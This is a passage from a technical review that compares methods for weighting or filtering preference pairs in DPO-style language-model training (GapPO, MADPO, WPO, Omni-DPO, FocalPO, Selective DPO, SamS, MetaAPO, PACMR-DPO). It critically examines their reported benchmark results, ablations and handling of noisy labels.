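| MADPO target for βΔ, averaged over both labels | 0.48 | 3.53 |
| GapPO weight | 0.3 | 3.6 |

GapPO gives the clear pair 12 times as much weight as the close one, whereas MADPO gives the close pair only 15% more weight than the clear one.

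GapPO and MADPO also react differently to the scale of the scores. If a developer doubles every score, GapPO's weights stay in the same ratio to each other, but MADPO's do not, because its formula treats h as the log-odds of a preference. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula produces values on that scale. Ratings from 1 to 5 are not on it, so they would need rescaling before they could replace h.

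Chang and colleagues tested GapPO on three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 prompts with responses scored by GPT-4. GapPO beat SimPO, IPO and two other variants of DPO, and brought the models' implicit rewards closer to the order of the annotation scores. The aim was to rank pairs more accurately, which favours a rule that concentrates on clear differences. Better ranking does not necessarily mean that the models also write better responses.

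### MADPO's experiment

Rho tested MADPO on the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, a very small language model by current standards. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Rho first fine-tuned the model on 12,000 positive reviews, then prompted it with 12,000 negative reviews and had it write two responses to each. A sentiment classifier scored every response between −3 and 3. To imitate human choice, Rho added Gumbel noise to both scores and labelled the response with the higher noisy score as chosen, so the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

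The data came in three versions. In the "high quality" version, the model wrote both responses. In the "low quality" version, one response in each pair was a real negative review, and the "medium" version mixed the two kinds of pair. Despite its name, the low-quality data has the least label noise, because a positive continuation and a negative review differ widely in score.

For each version, Rho trained a reward model and then the language model on the same 10,000 pairs. The classifier that had produced the labels also scored the results on 2,000 other prompts. The mean rewards were as follows.

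| Method | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| IPO | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| β-DPO | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| MADPO | 2.23 | 2.23 | 1.95 |

The standard errors are about 0.03, so MADPO's lead is much larger than the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. But the comparison was uneven. Rho ran DPO and IPO with only one setting, β = 0.1, and tried five settings of β-DPO and six of MADPO. Rho then reported the best setting of these two methods for each version of the data, and did not describe a separate set of prompts for choosing it.

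The missing runs with other values of β matter a great deal because MADPO's benefit could have come from letting the model move further from its reference. Five of the six MADPO settings had a threshold τ of 4 or more, and four had one of 7 or 10. The classifier's scores run from −3 to 3, so no true margin can exceed 6. With τ = 7 and c_max = 2, c lies between 1.36 and 2 for every true margin, so MADPO sharpens the target for all pairs, including the obvious ones. A target of c·h at β = 0.1 requires the same Δ as a target of h at β = 0.1 / c, so DPO with a β between 0.05 and 0.07 would have had similar targets. Rewards also rose with c_max on all three versions of the data, which is consistent with this explanation. Amini and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing methods at many values of β and measuring drift as well as reward.

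Rho's ablation switched off one half of the method at a time. The version that only amplified, with weights of 1 for margins beyond the threshold, had the highest reward or close to it in every setting. Rho concludes that learning aggressively from close pairs is the main source of the gain. But at τ = 7 the amplifying half covers nearly all pairs, and it has its largest effect on labels that the reward model contradicts. With c_max = 2, a label that the reward model supports by a margin of 3 has a weight of 1.05, and one that it contradicts by 3 has 0.06. No supported label can have a weight above 1.21. The amplifying half may therefore have worked mainly by discarding wrong labels.

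Rho reports that the variant that only damped obvious pairs also beat plain DPO on all three versions of the data when well tuned. The formula makes this hard to explain, because at τ = 7 it changes only pairs with an estimated margin above 7, and it lowers their weights by less than 1% with c_max = 2 and by at most about 5% with c_max = 4. Variation between training runs, or code that differs from the published formula, seems a more likely cause than the damping.

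In Amini and colleagues' film-review experiment, an offset that gave near-ties *less* weight also beat DPO. The task therefore can't determine whether near-ties should get more weight or less.

### Evidence that small margins teach little

The most direct evidence against close pairs comes from experiments on which pairs to train on. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2s, μ − s, μ, μ + s and μ + 2s, where μ is the prompt's mean score and s is the standard deviation. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained four models on each with DPO.

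Training on pairs with small margins improved the models, but much less than training on the same number of pairs with wider margins. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% on AlpacaEval 2 before training. This rose to 48.2% when the chosen response was at μ + 2s and the rejected one at μ − 2s, but only to 34.6% when the rejected response was at μ + s. None of the 84 trained models did worse than its starting point.

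A larger run with 400 samples per prompt shows that the widest margin is not the best either.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2s | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − s | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + s | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2s | 28.4% | |

Between μ − 2s and μ, the choice of rejected response makes little difference, so a weight proportional to the margin, like GapPO's, would be too steep. It would also give the most weight to pairs of the highest- and lowest-reward responses, which did worse than pairs in the middle of the table. Xiao and colleagues found that training on these pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best win rate, and they suspect overfitting. Their theoretical explanation is that log σ flattens out for large differences in reward. However, DPO's loss contains the implicit margin,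 so this explanation applies only if the implicit margins grow with the reward model's.

The table also suggests that the margin is only part of the problem, because at about the same margin, the models did worse when the rejected response was better. If the scores are roughly normal, the highest of 400 lies about 3s above the mean. The pairs (highest, μ + 2s) and (μ + 2s, μ + s) then have about the same margin, but their win rates are 28.4% and 35.2%. The pairs (highest, μ + s) and (μ + 2s, μ) both have a margin of about 2s, and their win rates are 42.3% and 46.8%. When a pair with a small margin comes from the top of the range, DPO pushes down one of the model's best responses, which it would not do with a close pair of mediocre responses.

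Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found the same trend with UltraFeedback's own ratings. They divided the data into three groups by margin and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each group. The win rate fell as the margins shrank. Because the groups were equal in size, this is good evidence that DPO learns less from close pairs when it trains only on them. The evidence is weaker for mixed datasets, where close pairs might add something that clear pairs lack.

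In a mixed dataset, the threshold may matter less. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested a method that repeats rounds of sampling, rating and DPO training. GPT-4o rated the responses from 0 to 6, and a pair was selected only if its ratings differed by a minimum margin. Raising this margin from 1 to 5 cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the win rates stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. A small set of clear pairs was about as useful as a set 82 times as large that included closer ones. However, each setting ran only once. Larger margins also meant fewer updates, so the results can't separate the value of clear pairs from the effect of shorter training.

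### A lower target for ambiguous pairs

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, keep every pair but require a smaller margin for the ambiguous ones. At each step, their method, γ-PO, searches for the required margins m that give the lowest average loss, with a penalty for uneven margins and with their average held constant. Lowering m reduces the loss most for pairs that the model barely separates, so these pairs get a lower m and well-separated pairs get a higher one. The method therefore measures ambiguity by the trained model's own margin and uses no outside score during training.

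The team describes this as a form of label smoothing, in which the loss allows for some chance that a label is wrong. Their formula for that chance sets the values of the two losses equal, which gives a negative probability for a close pair with a lowered target. The analogy holds for gradients, however. For a pair with a margin of 0.1, lowering m from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the gradient as much as keeping m at 0.4 and assuming that 2% of labels are wrong.

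Applying γ-PO to SimPO raised the average of three win rates from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard by 2.1 to 5.8 points on all four models tested. But it is doubtful that the treatment of ambiguous pairs caused the gains. On Mistral-7B, the required margins varied only between about 0.23 and 0.28. This 0.05 difference changes a pair's gradient by at most 5%, yet the average win rate rose from 26.9% to 29.0%. Tuning may have contributed, since the team lists a base margin of 0.15 for γ-PO on this model but searched only values from 0.3 upwards for plain SimPO.

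Sun and colleagues tested γ-PO's robustness by flipping random labels in the Mistral data. Its lead over SimPO was 2.1 points on the original labels, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped. If γ-PO works by suppressing noise, its lead should have grown as the labels became noisier. However, random flips are an imperfect test because they affect clear pairs as often as ambiguous ones, whereas real annotators make most of their mistakes on ambiguous pairs.

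The method rDPO applies uniform smoothing, assuming the same error rate for every pair. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average win rate was 39.5% with DPO, 44.2% with rDPO and 45.7% with the DPO version of γ-PO. rDPO therefore achieved about three quarters of γ-PO's gain over DPO without distinguishing between pairs.

### What could reconcile the results

The effect of these weights depends largely on whether the score can contradict the label. In Rho's experiment, noise had reversed many labels, and the reward model could identify some of them. Xiao and colleagues took both their labels and their margins from the same reward model, so the margin was never negative and could not reveal a mistake. MADPO would have had little effect on their data because its weights stay close to 1 when the scores and labels agree.

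Many real datasets are more like Rho's in this respect. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in popular preference datasets, a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs. Some of these disagreements are mistakes by the reward model, but a developer who uses the absolute margin, as GapPO does, gives a strongly contradicted label as much weight as a strongly supported one. It makes sense to treat the sign of the margin separately from its size, and to check a sample of contradicted pairs by hand before deciding how to handle them.

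The reliability of the remaining labels may matter too. On a dataset with small gaps but reliable rankings, *ξ-DPO* did best with a threshold that reduced the influence of well-separated pairs. A higher threshold, which kept nearly all of them at full strength, sharply reduced performance and made the model's output repetitive. On a dataset with larger gaps and less reliable close pairs, the higher threshold worked better. Label reliability is a plausible explanation for this reversal, but it is not established because the two datasets were used with different models.

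"Small margin" also refers to different pairs in different papers. *Less is More* (2025) compared the margins from an external reward model with implicit margins and found almost no correlation between them on four datasets, although the implicit margins of different language models agreed closely. The ambiguous pairs of Sun and colleagues are therefore mostly not the close pairs of Xiao and colleagues, and a result about one group is weak evidence about the other. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) notes that the two margins can lead to opposite judgements of the same pair, and proposes a score that combines them. A pair scores highly when its reward-model margin is large and its implicit margin is close to zero. It scores lower when the language model clearly ranks the two responses in the opposite order, because the reward model may be wrong.

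The choice of judge may also have favoured MADPO. Rho trained the reward model on labels from the same classifier that judged the final responses, so even a small difference in score was a real difference by the standard of the test. Xiao and colleagues used one model to score the training pairs and another to judge the results. A small difference in one model's scores may be noise by the other's standard, while a large one is more likely to reflect something that both measure.

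Finally, a close pair can be a poor comparison and still contain a good response. Pang and colleagues trained a model with DPO on the clearer pairs of UltraFeedback, then tried three ways of handling the 7,387 pairs with a margin below 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses gave a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than dropping the pairs or continuing with DPO. They argue that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when the two are nearly alike, and that fine-tuning on the chosen one avoids this.

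The full method raised that win rate from plain DPO's 9.4% to 14.4%, although its score on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The benefit also depended on sending few pairs to fine-tuning. When the team raised the threshold to 1.5, which sent about half the dataset to fine-tuning, the AlpacaEval 2 figure dropped to 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training. The long final stage of fine-tuning may have erased what the model learned from DPO, or the pairs with margins between 0.5 and 1.5 may contain comparisons that DPO can use. In either case, DPO's unreliability on a few thousand pairs with small margins is a poor reason to discard the comparisons in tens of thousands of others.

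## Weights based on the model's current state, and learned weights

A pair's reward margin is fixed, but how much the model can learn from the pair changes as it trains. Several methods therefore recompute each pair's weight at every step, mostly from probabilities that DPO already computes. This risks circularity, because one can't tell from the model's own probabilities whether a pair is mislabelled or just not yet learned.

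### WPO: more weight for responses the model might write

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) aims to make better use of responses from other models by giving more weight to pairs that resemble the current model's output. The derivation starts from a hypothetical procedure in which a developer repeatedly picks a prompt, has the current model write two responses, and keeps the pair only if the dataset already contains it with a label. After enough draws, each pair appears in proportion to π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x). Multiplying the pair's DPO loss by this product has the same average effect without sampling.

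The raw product is unusable for long responses. If one 200-token response has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and another has −1.1, the first is about 485 million times as probable, so a single pair could take nearly all the weight in a batch. Zhou and colleagues therefore normalise for length:

w(x, y) = exp[(1/|y|) log π(y | x)],

where |y| is the number of tokens. The pair's detached weight is w(x, y_w) · w(x, y_l). For the two responses above, the ratio falls from 485 million to 1.1. Unlikely responses still get little weight. A pair whose responses both average −0.5 per token has a weight of 0.37, while a pair at −1.5 has 0.05. But the normalised weights no longer match the thought experiment, which would ignore almost all borrowed pairs. In practice they express a mild preference for text that the model considers probable.

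WPO also corrects for differences between prompts. A model spreads its probability over many tokens when it writes a story, so even its own stories would otherwise get low weights. WPO divides each token's probability by Σπ(v)², summed over every token v in the vocabulary, which is the average probability of a sampled token. If ten tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1 and the sum is also 0.1, so the ratio is 1. If one token is certain, the ratio is again 1. The model's own samples therefore get weights near 1 on any prompt. All these quantities come from the forward pass that DPO already runs.

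Zhou and colleagues trained each model five times on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.6% with DPO and 24.4% with WPO for Mistral-7B, and 28.2% and 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The standard deviations between runs were 0.5 to 1.4 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral-7B scored 22.0% without the second correction, and 23.0% with division by the probability of the most likely token in its place.

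WPO's weights are usually below 1, and no control run had the same average weight, so smaller updates overall could explain its gains. Another ablation gives partial evidence against this. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting by the chosen response alone was usually worse than plain DPO. Both variants shrink the average update, so that shrinkage can't easily explain why one helps and the other hurts. The benefit seems to come mainly from doing less to lower the probability of responses that the model would not write anyway.

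### Omni-DPO: data quality times current performance

A pair of probable responses can still have an unreliable label, or the model may already rank it well. Omni-DPO, from Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-DPO*, has one factor for each problem and multiplies them:

w_qual = σ(η(S_w − S_l)),

w_perf = [1 − σ(βs − τ)]^γ.

S_w and S_l are scores from an outside judge, and η sets their scale. The quantity s is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's, τ is a threshold, and γ is 3 in the team's text experiments. A small extra term in the loss raises the probability of a highly rated chosen response when that probability falls below the reference model's. The judge's scores can be prepared before training, and the log-probabilities come from the usual forward pass.

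The quality factor is a mild reward-margin weight. It is 0.5 for a tie and can't exceed 1, so no supported label counts more than twice as much as another on this factor. The performance factor is far steeper. With γ = 3, it is 0.68 when βs is 2 below the threshold, 0.125 at the threshold and 0.0017 when βs is 2 above it, so pairs that the model already ranks well almost drop out of training.

Peng and colleagues first tried the standard focal loss, a method from object detection that multiplies the loss by (1 − p)^γ, with p = σ(βΔ), but it made training unstable. They attribute this to the reference model, because a large Δ requires the model to widen a gap that may already be wide in the reference. The constant τ removes this requirement, so the factor depends on how the model currently ranks the pair, not on how far training has moved the model.

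The ablation below uses two versions of Llama-3-8B. Base had only supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct is Meta's finished chat model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.

| Version | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Omni-DPO | 23.8% | 23.9% | 47.2% | 37.3% |
| Without quality factor | 19.7% | 22.8% | 44.7% | 36.1% |
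| Without performance factor | 22.1% | 21.4% | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| Without length normalisation | 5.2% | 2.7% | 47.0% | 38.4% |
| SimPO | 19.4% | 23.4% | 44.7% | 33.8% |

Removing either factor lowered every score in the table, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Without the quality factor, both AlpacaEval scores are almost the same as SimPO's, so the performance factor did little on that benchmark by itself. Length normalisation mattered most for the Base model, which did worse without it than before any preference training, but it made almost no difference to Instruct. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, so gaps of about a point may be due to chance. It also lacks a run matched for average weight, which the performance factor lowers considerably.

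### The dispute over misranked pairs

Omni-DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and researchers disagree about whether this is wise. Chen and colleagues had found that DPO rarely corrects such pairs, which could mean either that these pairs need more weight or that extra weight on them is wasted.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, draw the first conclusion. They start from SimPO and replace its constant margin with one that depends on the pair, so the loss is −log σ(βs − m). For each batch, the method computes the mean μ and standard deviation d of βs. Then

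g = max[μ(μ − βs) / d, 0],

and m is βe^g if g is positive and 0 otherwise. The code detaches m, and the extra computation is negligible.

The formula doesn't quite match its description, because the largest boost goes to pairs just below the batch average. Take μ = 1, d = 1 and β = 3, the value that worked best in the team's tests. A misranked pair at βs = −1 gets a margin of 22, but this only raises the sigmoid factor in its gradient from 0.73 to almost 1, because a sigmoid can't exceed 1. A pair at βs = 0.9, which the model already ranks correctly, gets a margin of 3.3, and its factor rises from 0.29 to 0.92. If μ is negative, as it can be early in training, the printed formula reverses and gives margins only to pairs above the average.

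AMaPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO on all four models tested, by 1.4 to 4.4 points. In the ablation on Llama-3-8B-Base, the full method's 26.3% beat all four reduced versions, which scored between 20.7% and 24.8%, but on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three of the four reduced versions beat the full method's 46.1%. The best of them, at 48.6%, also gave margins to well-ranked pairs, which AMaPO is designed to avoid. Deng and colleagues nevertheless describe every component as necessary, pointing to small drops on another benchmark, MT-Bench. Misranking also remained common on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the better response has the worse style. Llama-3-8B-Base ranked 25.4% of these pairs correctly with AMaPO and 23.3% with SimPO, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

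Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, draw the opposite conclusion and turn the focal loss around. Their loss is −p^γ log p, with p = σ(βΔ) and γ = 0.05. It needs nothing beyond DPO's own margin. The weight is not detached, so the gradient with respect to Δ has size

β · p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ log p).

The next table gives this size divided by β. Its last row shows the reverse setting, which the team tested for comparison. That setting emphasises misranked pairs with a weight of 1 − p.

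| Loss | βΔ = −5 | βΔ = −2 | βΔ = 0 | βΔ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| FocalPO | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Weight of 1 − p | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

By its formula, FocalPO gives the most weight to pairs at about βΔ = −2.2, which the model clearly ranks wrongly, although Liu and colleagues describe the weight as highest for margins near zero. A pair at −2 gets six times the weight of one at 2, compared with 7.4 times under DPO. FocalPO is therefore a small correction to DPO that mostly affects the worst-ranked pairs.

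With FocalPO, the length-controlled win rate was 23.9% for Mistral-7B and 54.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 20.6% and 48.2% for DPO. In the direct test, emphasising misranked pairs did worse than DPO, and emphasising correctly ranked pairs did better. But the two settings differ greatly in strength. Weighting by 1 − p raises the ratio between the pairs at −2 and 2 from 7.4 to 36, while FocalPO lowers it only to 6. The result is evidence against strongly emphasising misranked pairs, but it doesn't show that mild emphasis would hurt.

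### Dropping difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, go further and remove the hardest pairs. They first checked whether difficulty is a stable property. In ten runs on each of four models, they recorded the training step after which βΔ stayed above 0.4 for each of 300 held-out pairs. The models learned the pairs in much the same order, even with different training data and random seeds.

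Tracking every pair after every step takes a lot of compute, so the team instead scores each pair by its loss under models that have not trained on it. They split the dataset in half at random, train one model on each half with DPO, and measure each model's loss on the other half. They repeat this for three splits, which gives six models in total, and average the three losses for each pair. The ranking by this score correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with the learning order. The final method, Selective DPO, trains a new model on the easiest part of the data, in order from easy to difficult.

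On UltraFeedback, including the difficult half lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The harm was smaller on Argilla-7K, a cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs, not from the order of the easy ones.

Gao and colleagues argue that these pairs are mostly too hard for the model, not mislabelled. They flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla-7K, and Mistral-7B's performance still dropped when training reached them. This rules out little beyond the possibility that nearly all of the original labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, for example, flipping them all would make 70% wrong, and performance could still drop. The hard pairs do more harm on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, and this suggests that mislabelling accounts for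 part of the difficulty.

Their better evidence for a capacity limit comes from varying model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla-7K, ten times each, and fitted a curve to the results. The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for the smallest model to 81% for the largest. Wrong labels alone would not obviously produce this pattern, since a larger model can't learn anything useful from them either.

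Gao and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2 win rates 9–16% higher for Selective DPO than for DPO. Other teams that used Selective DPO as a baseline saw less benefit. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise in raw win rate from 37.9% to 40.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise from 18.2% to 21.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but a fall in the length-controlled win rate from 25.2% to 20.7%.

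Differences in model size or data don't explain the dispute, because the experiments overlap heavily.

| | AMaPO | FocalPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult pairs | Larger margin | Less weight | Dropped |
| Models | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5 (3B to 14B), Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Borrowed data | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, Argilla-7K |
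| Model's own responses | Yes, ranked by PairRM | Yes, ranked by ArmoRM | No |

The methods differ more in what they count as difficult. AMaPO measures difficulty by the model's current ranking, FocalPO by the change since training began, and Selective DPO by whether a pair stays difficult after a model has trained on half the dataset. A pair that the model currently ranks wrongly may be easy to learn from similar examples, so AMaPO can reasonably emphasise some of the pairs that Selective DPO would keep. *DynamicFocalPO* (2026) accounts for this by starting with correctly ranked pairs and adding harder ones during training. It outperformed DPO and FocalPO on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

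How a method treats misranked pairs may also matter less than the dispute implies. On fine-tuned Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rates were 24.4% for WPO, 24.3% for AMaPO and 23.9% for FocalPO. The set-ups were not identical, but the win rates of these three quite different weighting rules varied no more than those Zhou and colleagues saw between runs of a single method.

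### SamS: learning which half of a batch to use

A developer can also train a separate, much smaller network to choose the weights instead of fixing a rule in advance. SamS, the method of Huang and colleagues, uses such a network, called a scheduler, to filter pairs. At each step, the language model runs a forward pass on 64 pairs. The scheduler takes the model's internal activations for each pair as input and predicts a reward, and only the 32 pairs with the highest predictions contribute to the update. Another small network estimates how wrong each prediction may be, and SamS adds this estimate to the prediction so that the scheduler also selects unfamiliar kinds of pair.

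The scheduler learns from a reward with two parts:

reward = c·σ(r_batch) + (1 − c)·σ(r_pair), with c between 0 and 1.

The batch part measures how much the sum of e^loss fell between the current batch and the next one. It needs no extra computation, because training computes the next batch's losses anyway. For DPO, e^loss equals 1 + e^(−βΔ), so badly misranked pairs dominate the sum. However, the batch part is the same for all 32 selected pairs, and it also changes if the next batch happens to be easier. Only the pair part therefore gives direct information about individual pairs. It is the sum of the implicit margin and a measure of how improbable the chosen response is, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

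SamS therefore favours well-ranked pairs with improbable chosen responses, whereas WPO favours pairs with probable ones. SamS's formula also uses the total log-probability of the chosen response, not the average per token, so it tends to favour long responses. This could help explain why Mistral-7B-Instruct's raw win rate rose 11.3 points over DPO but its length-controlled win rate rose only 6.8.

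As their main control, Huang and colleagues also trained models on a random half of each batch. This is a good control because it separates the effect of which pairs are used from the effect of how many. The length-controlled win rates were as follows.

| Model | DPO, all pairs | DPO, random half | SamS, selected half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.8% | 25.2% | 33.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3% | 37.5% | 42.2% |

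The selection clearly matters, but a developer who could use all the data would gain 1.9 points on Llama, not 4.7. SamS took 2.4 hours on that model, compared with 2.3 for DPO, and used 18% less memory. Selective DPO scored 41.7% but took 7.2 hours, most of them spent on the six extra models. Using SamS on the pairs Selective DPO kept raised the score to 46.5%, so the two filters don't just remove the same pairs.

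In a separate test, the team flipped 20% of the labels in a dialogue dataset and trained Pythia-2.8B on it. The model's accuracy on test comparisons fell from about 64% to 58% with DPO, and from 67% to 64% with SamS.

### MetaAPO: weights that decide when to collect new responses

The methods so far have to make do with the pairs in the dataset. MetaAPO, the method of Yang and colleagues, also uses its weight to decide which prompts need new responses. A small network h reads the score log σ(βΔ) of an existing pair and returns a weight w between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − w, the current model writes eight new responses to the prompt, and a reward model picks out a new chosen and rejected response. The loss then combines the two pairs:

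L = w · L_old + (1 − w) · L_new.

If w = 0.3, for example, the prompt has a 70% chance of getting new responses. If it does, the old pair has a weight of 0.3 and the new pair has a weight of 0.7.

In the published algorithm, training uses only prompts that received new responses. An old pair's expected influence is therefore (1 − w) · w, which is largest at w = 0.5. A pair with a weight of 0.9 has an expected influence of only 0.09, the same as a pair with a weight of 0.1. A high weight in MetaAPO mainly means that the prompt needs no more attention, although Yang and colleagues describe it as reinforcing reliable data.

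Every eight training steps, the method freezes the language model and updates h to minimise the same combined loss. This lowers w where the new pairs have a smaller loss than the old ones, and raises it where their loss is larger. As in the method of Liang and colleagues, the loss is linear in the weight, so the weight that minimises it is always 0 or 1. Intermediate values remain only because h is a small, smooth network that never fully converges. The update also gives more weight to whichever pair the model already fits better, which is not necessarily the more useful one.

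On Llama-3.1-8B, MetaAPO had a length-controlled win rate of 43.2%, compared with 40.0% for a standard method that collects new responses to every prompt. It needed new responses for 58% of the prompts and took about half the time. The ablations test the sampling and the loss weights separately.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Prompts with new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MetaAPO | 43.2% | 43.9% | 58% |
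| New responses for a random half | 38.5% | 37.3% | 50% |
| New responses below a fixed score | 42.9% | 40.7% | 53% |
| New responses for every prompt | 42.0% | 40.2% | 100% |
| Equal loss weights of 0.5 | 37.7% | 39.2% | 67% |
| Fixed sigmoid in place of h | 40.5% | 38.3% | 61% |

The loss weights contributed more than the learned sampling rule, since choosing prompts with a simple threshold on the score worked nearly as well on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the network with a fixed sigmoid lowered results by 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.6 points on Arena-Hard. Learning the weighting function was worthwhile here, although the size of the benefit depends on how well the team chose the fixed function.

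### PACMR-DPO: learning weights from noisy labels

Learned weights need a signal that shows whether they are working. Earlier methods often took this signal from a small set of pairs with carefully checked labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) replaces the checked labels with a consistency test. Its method, PACMR-DPO, translates a prompt from English into Chinese and back. The prompt's meaning should stay the same, so the model's preference between the two responses should too.

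Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A to B, but 30% of the labels are flipped at random. The share of labels in favour of A is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, and plain DPO learns this weaker preference. The log-odds are 0.49 for 62% and 1.39 for the true 80%. Weighting shifts the learned log-odds by the logarithm of the ratio between the weights of the two labels, so to recover the true preference, labels in favour of A should have e^0.90, or about 2.5, times the weight of the others.

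PACMR-DPO uses a weight with two adjustable parts:

w = σ(a·βΔ + b).

A small network computes a and b for each pair from βΔ and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards. Each training step first makes a trial update of the language model with the current weights. The trial model then predicts which response is better in each pair of another batch, using the original prompts, and the method keeps the pairs for which its confidence in either direction is at least 60%. The consistency loss measures how far the model's predictions with the translated prompts differ from these predictions. The method then moves the parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the gradient of this loss and measures each training pair's loss at both points. The difference shows whether training on the pair would make the model more consistent, and the network learns to raise the weights of pairs that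 would. Finally, the method recomputes the weights and makes the real update.

This requires several extra passes through the language model at every step. Qu and colleagues limit the computation by training only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters.

A much cheaper alternative is to fix a = 1 and b = 0, which gives w = σ(βΔ). With this weight detached, the gradient has size βσ(βΔ)σ(−βΔ). It is largest at Δ = 0 and fades in both directions, so the model largely ignores labels that it strongly contradicts. This is also the gradient of the loss 1 − σ(βΔ), whose values for a label and its opposite always add up to 1. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, the average loss is therefore

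ε + (1 − 2ε) × (loss on the correct labels).

Randomly flipping labels leaves the best solution unchanged and only weakens the push towards it. The push falls to 60% of its full strength when 20% of labels are flipped, to 40% when 30% are flipped, and to 20% when 40% are flipped.

Qu and colleagues compared the fixed and learned weights on Llama-2-7B, using Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH). GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with plain DPO on the same noisy labels. The win rates below count ties as non-wins, so a figure under 50% can still mean more wins than losses. The last column is calculated from the average weights the team reports for flipped and unflipped pairs.

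| Task | Labels flipped | Fixed weight, win rate | Learned weight, win rate | Flipped pairs' share of learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 55.00% | 61.63% | 10% |
| TL;DR | 30% | 61.50% | 61.13% | 20% |
| TL;DR | 40% | 49.38% | 61.13% | 33% |
| HH | 20% | 62.63% | 65.13% | 15% |
| HH | 30% | 63.88% | 74.00% | 24% |
| HH | 40% | 37.50% | 40.63% | 39% |

With 30% of labels flipped on TL;DR, the fixed weight did better by only three prompts out of 800. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the learned weight has a clear lead in only three of the six rows. The largest lead is on TL;DR with 40% of labels flipped, where the fixed weight's push is weakest.

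The learned weight's lead over the fixed weight on TL;DR with 20% of pairs flipped depends on the 60% confidence threshold. With thresholds of 55% and 70%, its win rate fell to 54.63% and 50.88%, both below the fixed weight's 55.00%. The gains also don't closely follow how well the network identifies wrong labels. The highest win rate, 74%, came from a setting in which flipped pairs still had 24% of the weight. On HH with 40% of pairs flipped, the network hardly distinguished flipped pairs from unflipped ones.

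The consistency test worked well. Qu and colleagues trained the same weighting network on pairs with correct labels instead, and PACMR-DPO beat that version by 8.9 points on TL;DR and 6.3 on HH with 20% of labels flipped. In the other four settings, the two differed by at most 1.7 points. Qu and colleagues suggest that the set of correct pairs may not have represented the full dataset well.

All these results concern random flips, the kind of noise the fixed weight suits best. If annotators share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, the model can learn it early in training. Both weights then favour the biased labels, and translating the prompt won't reveal the problem because the biased judgement is consistent. Long training carries a similar risk, since a model that has memorised a wrong label gives it a large Δ and therefore a high weight. The experiments used a single epoch.

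### Choosing a method

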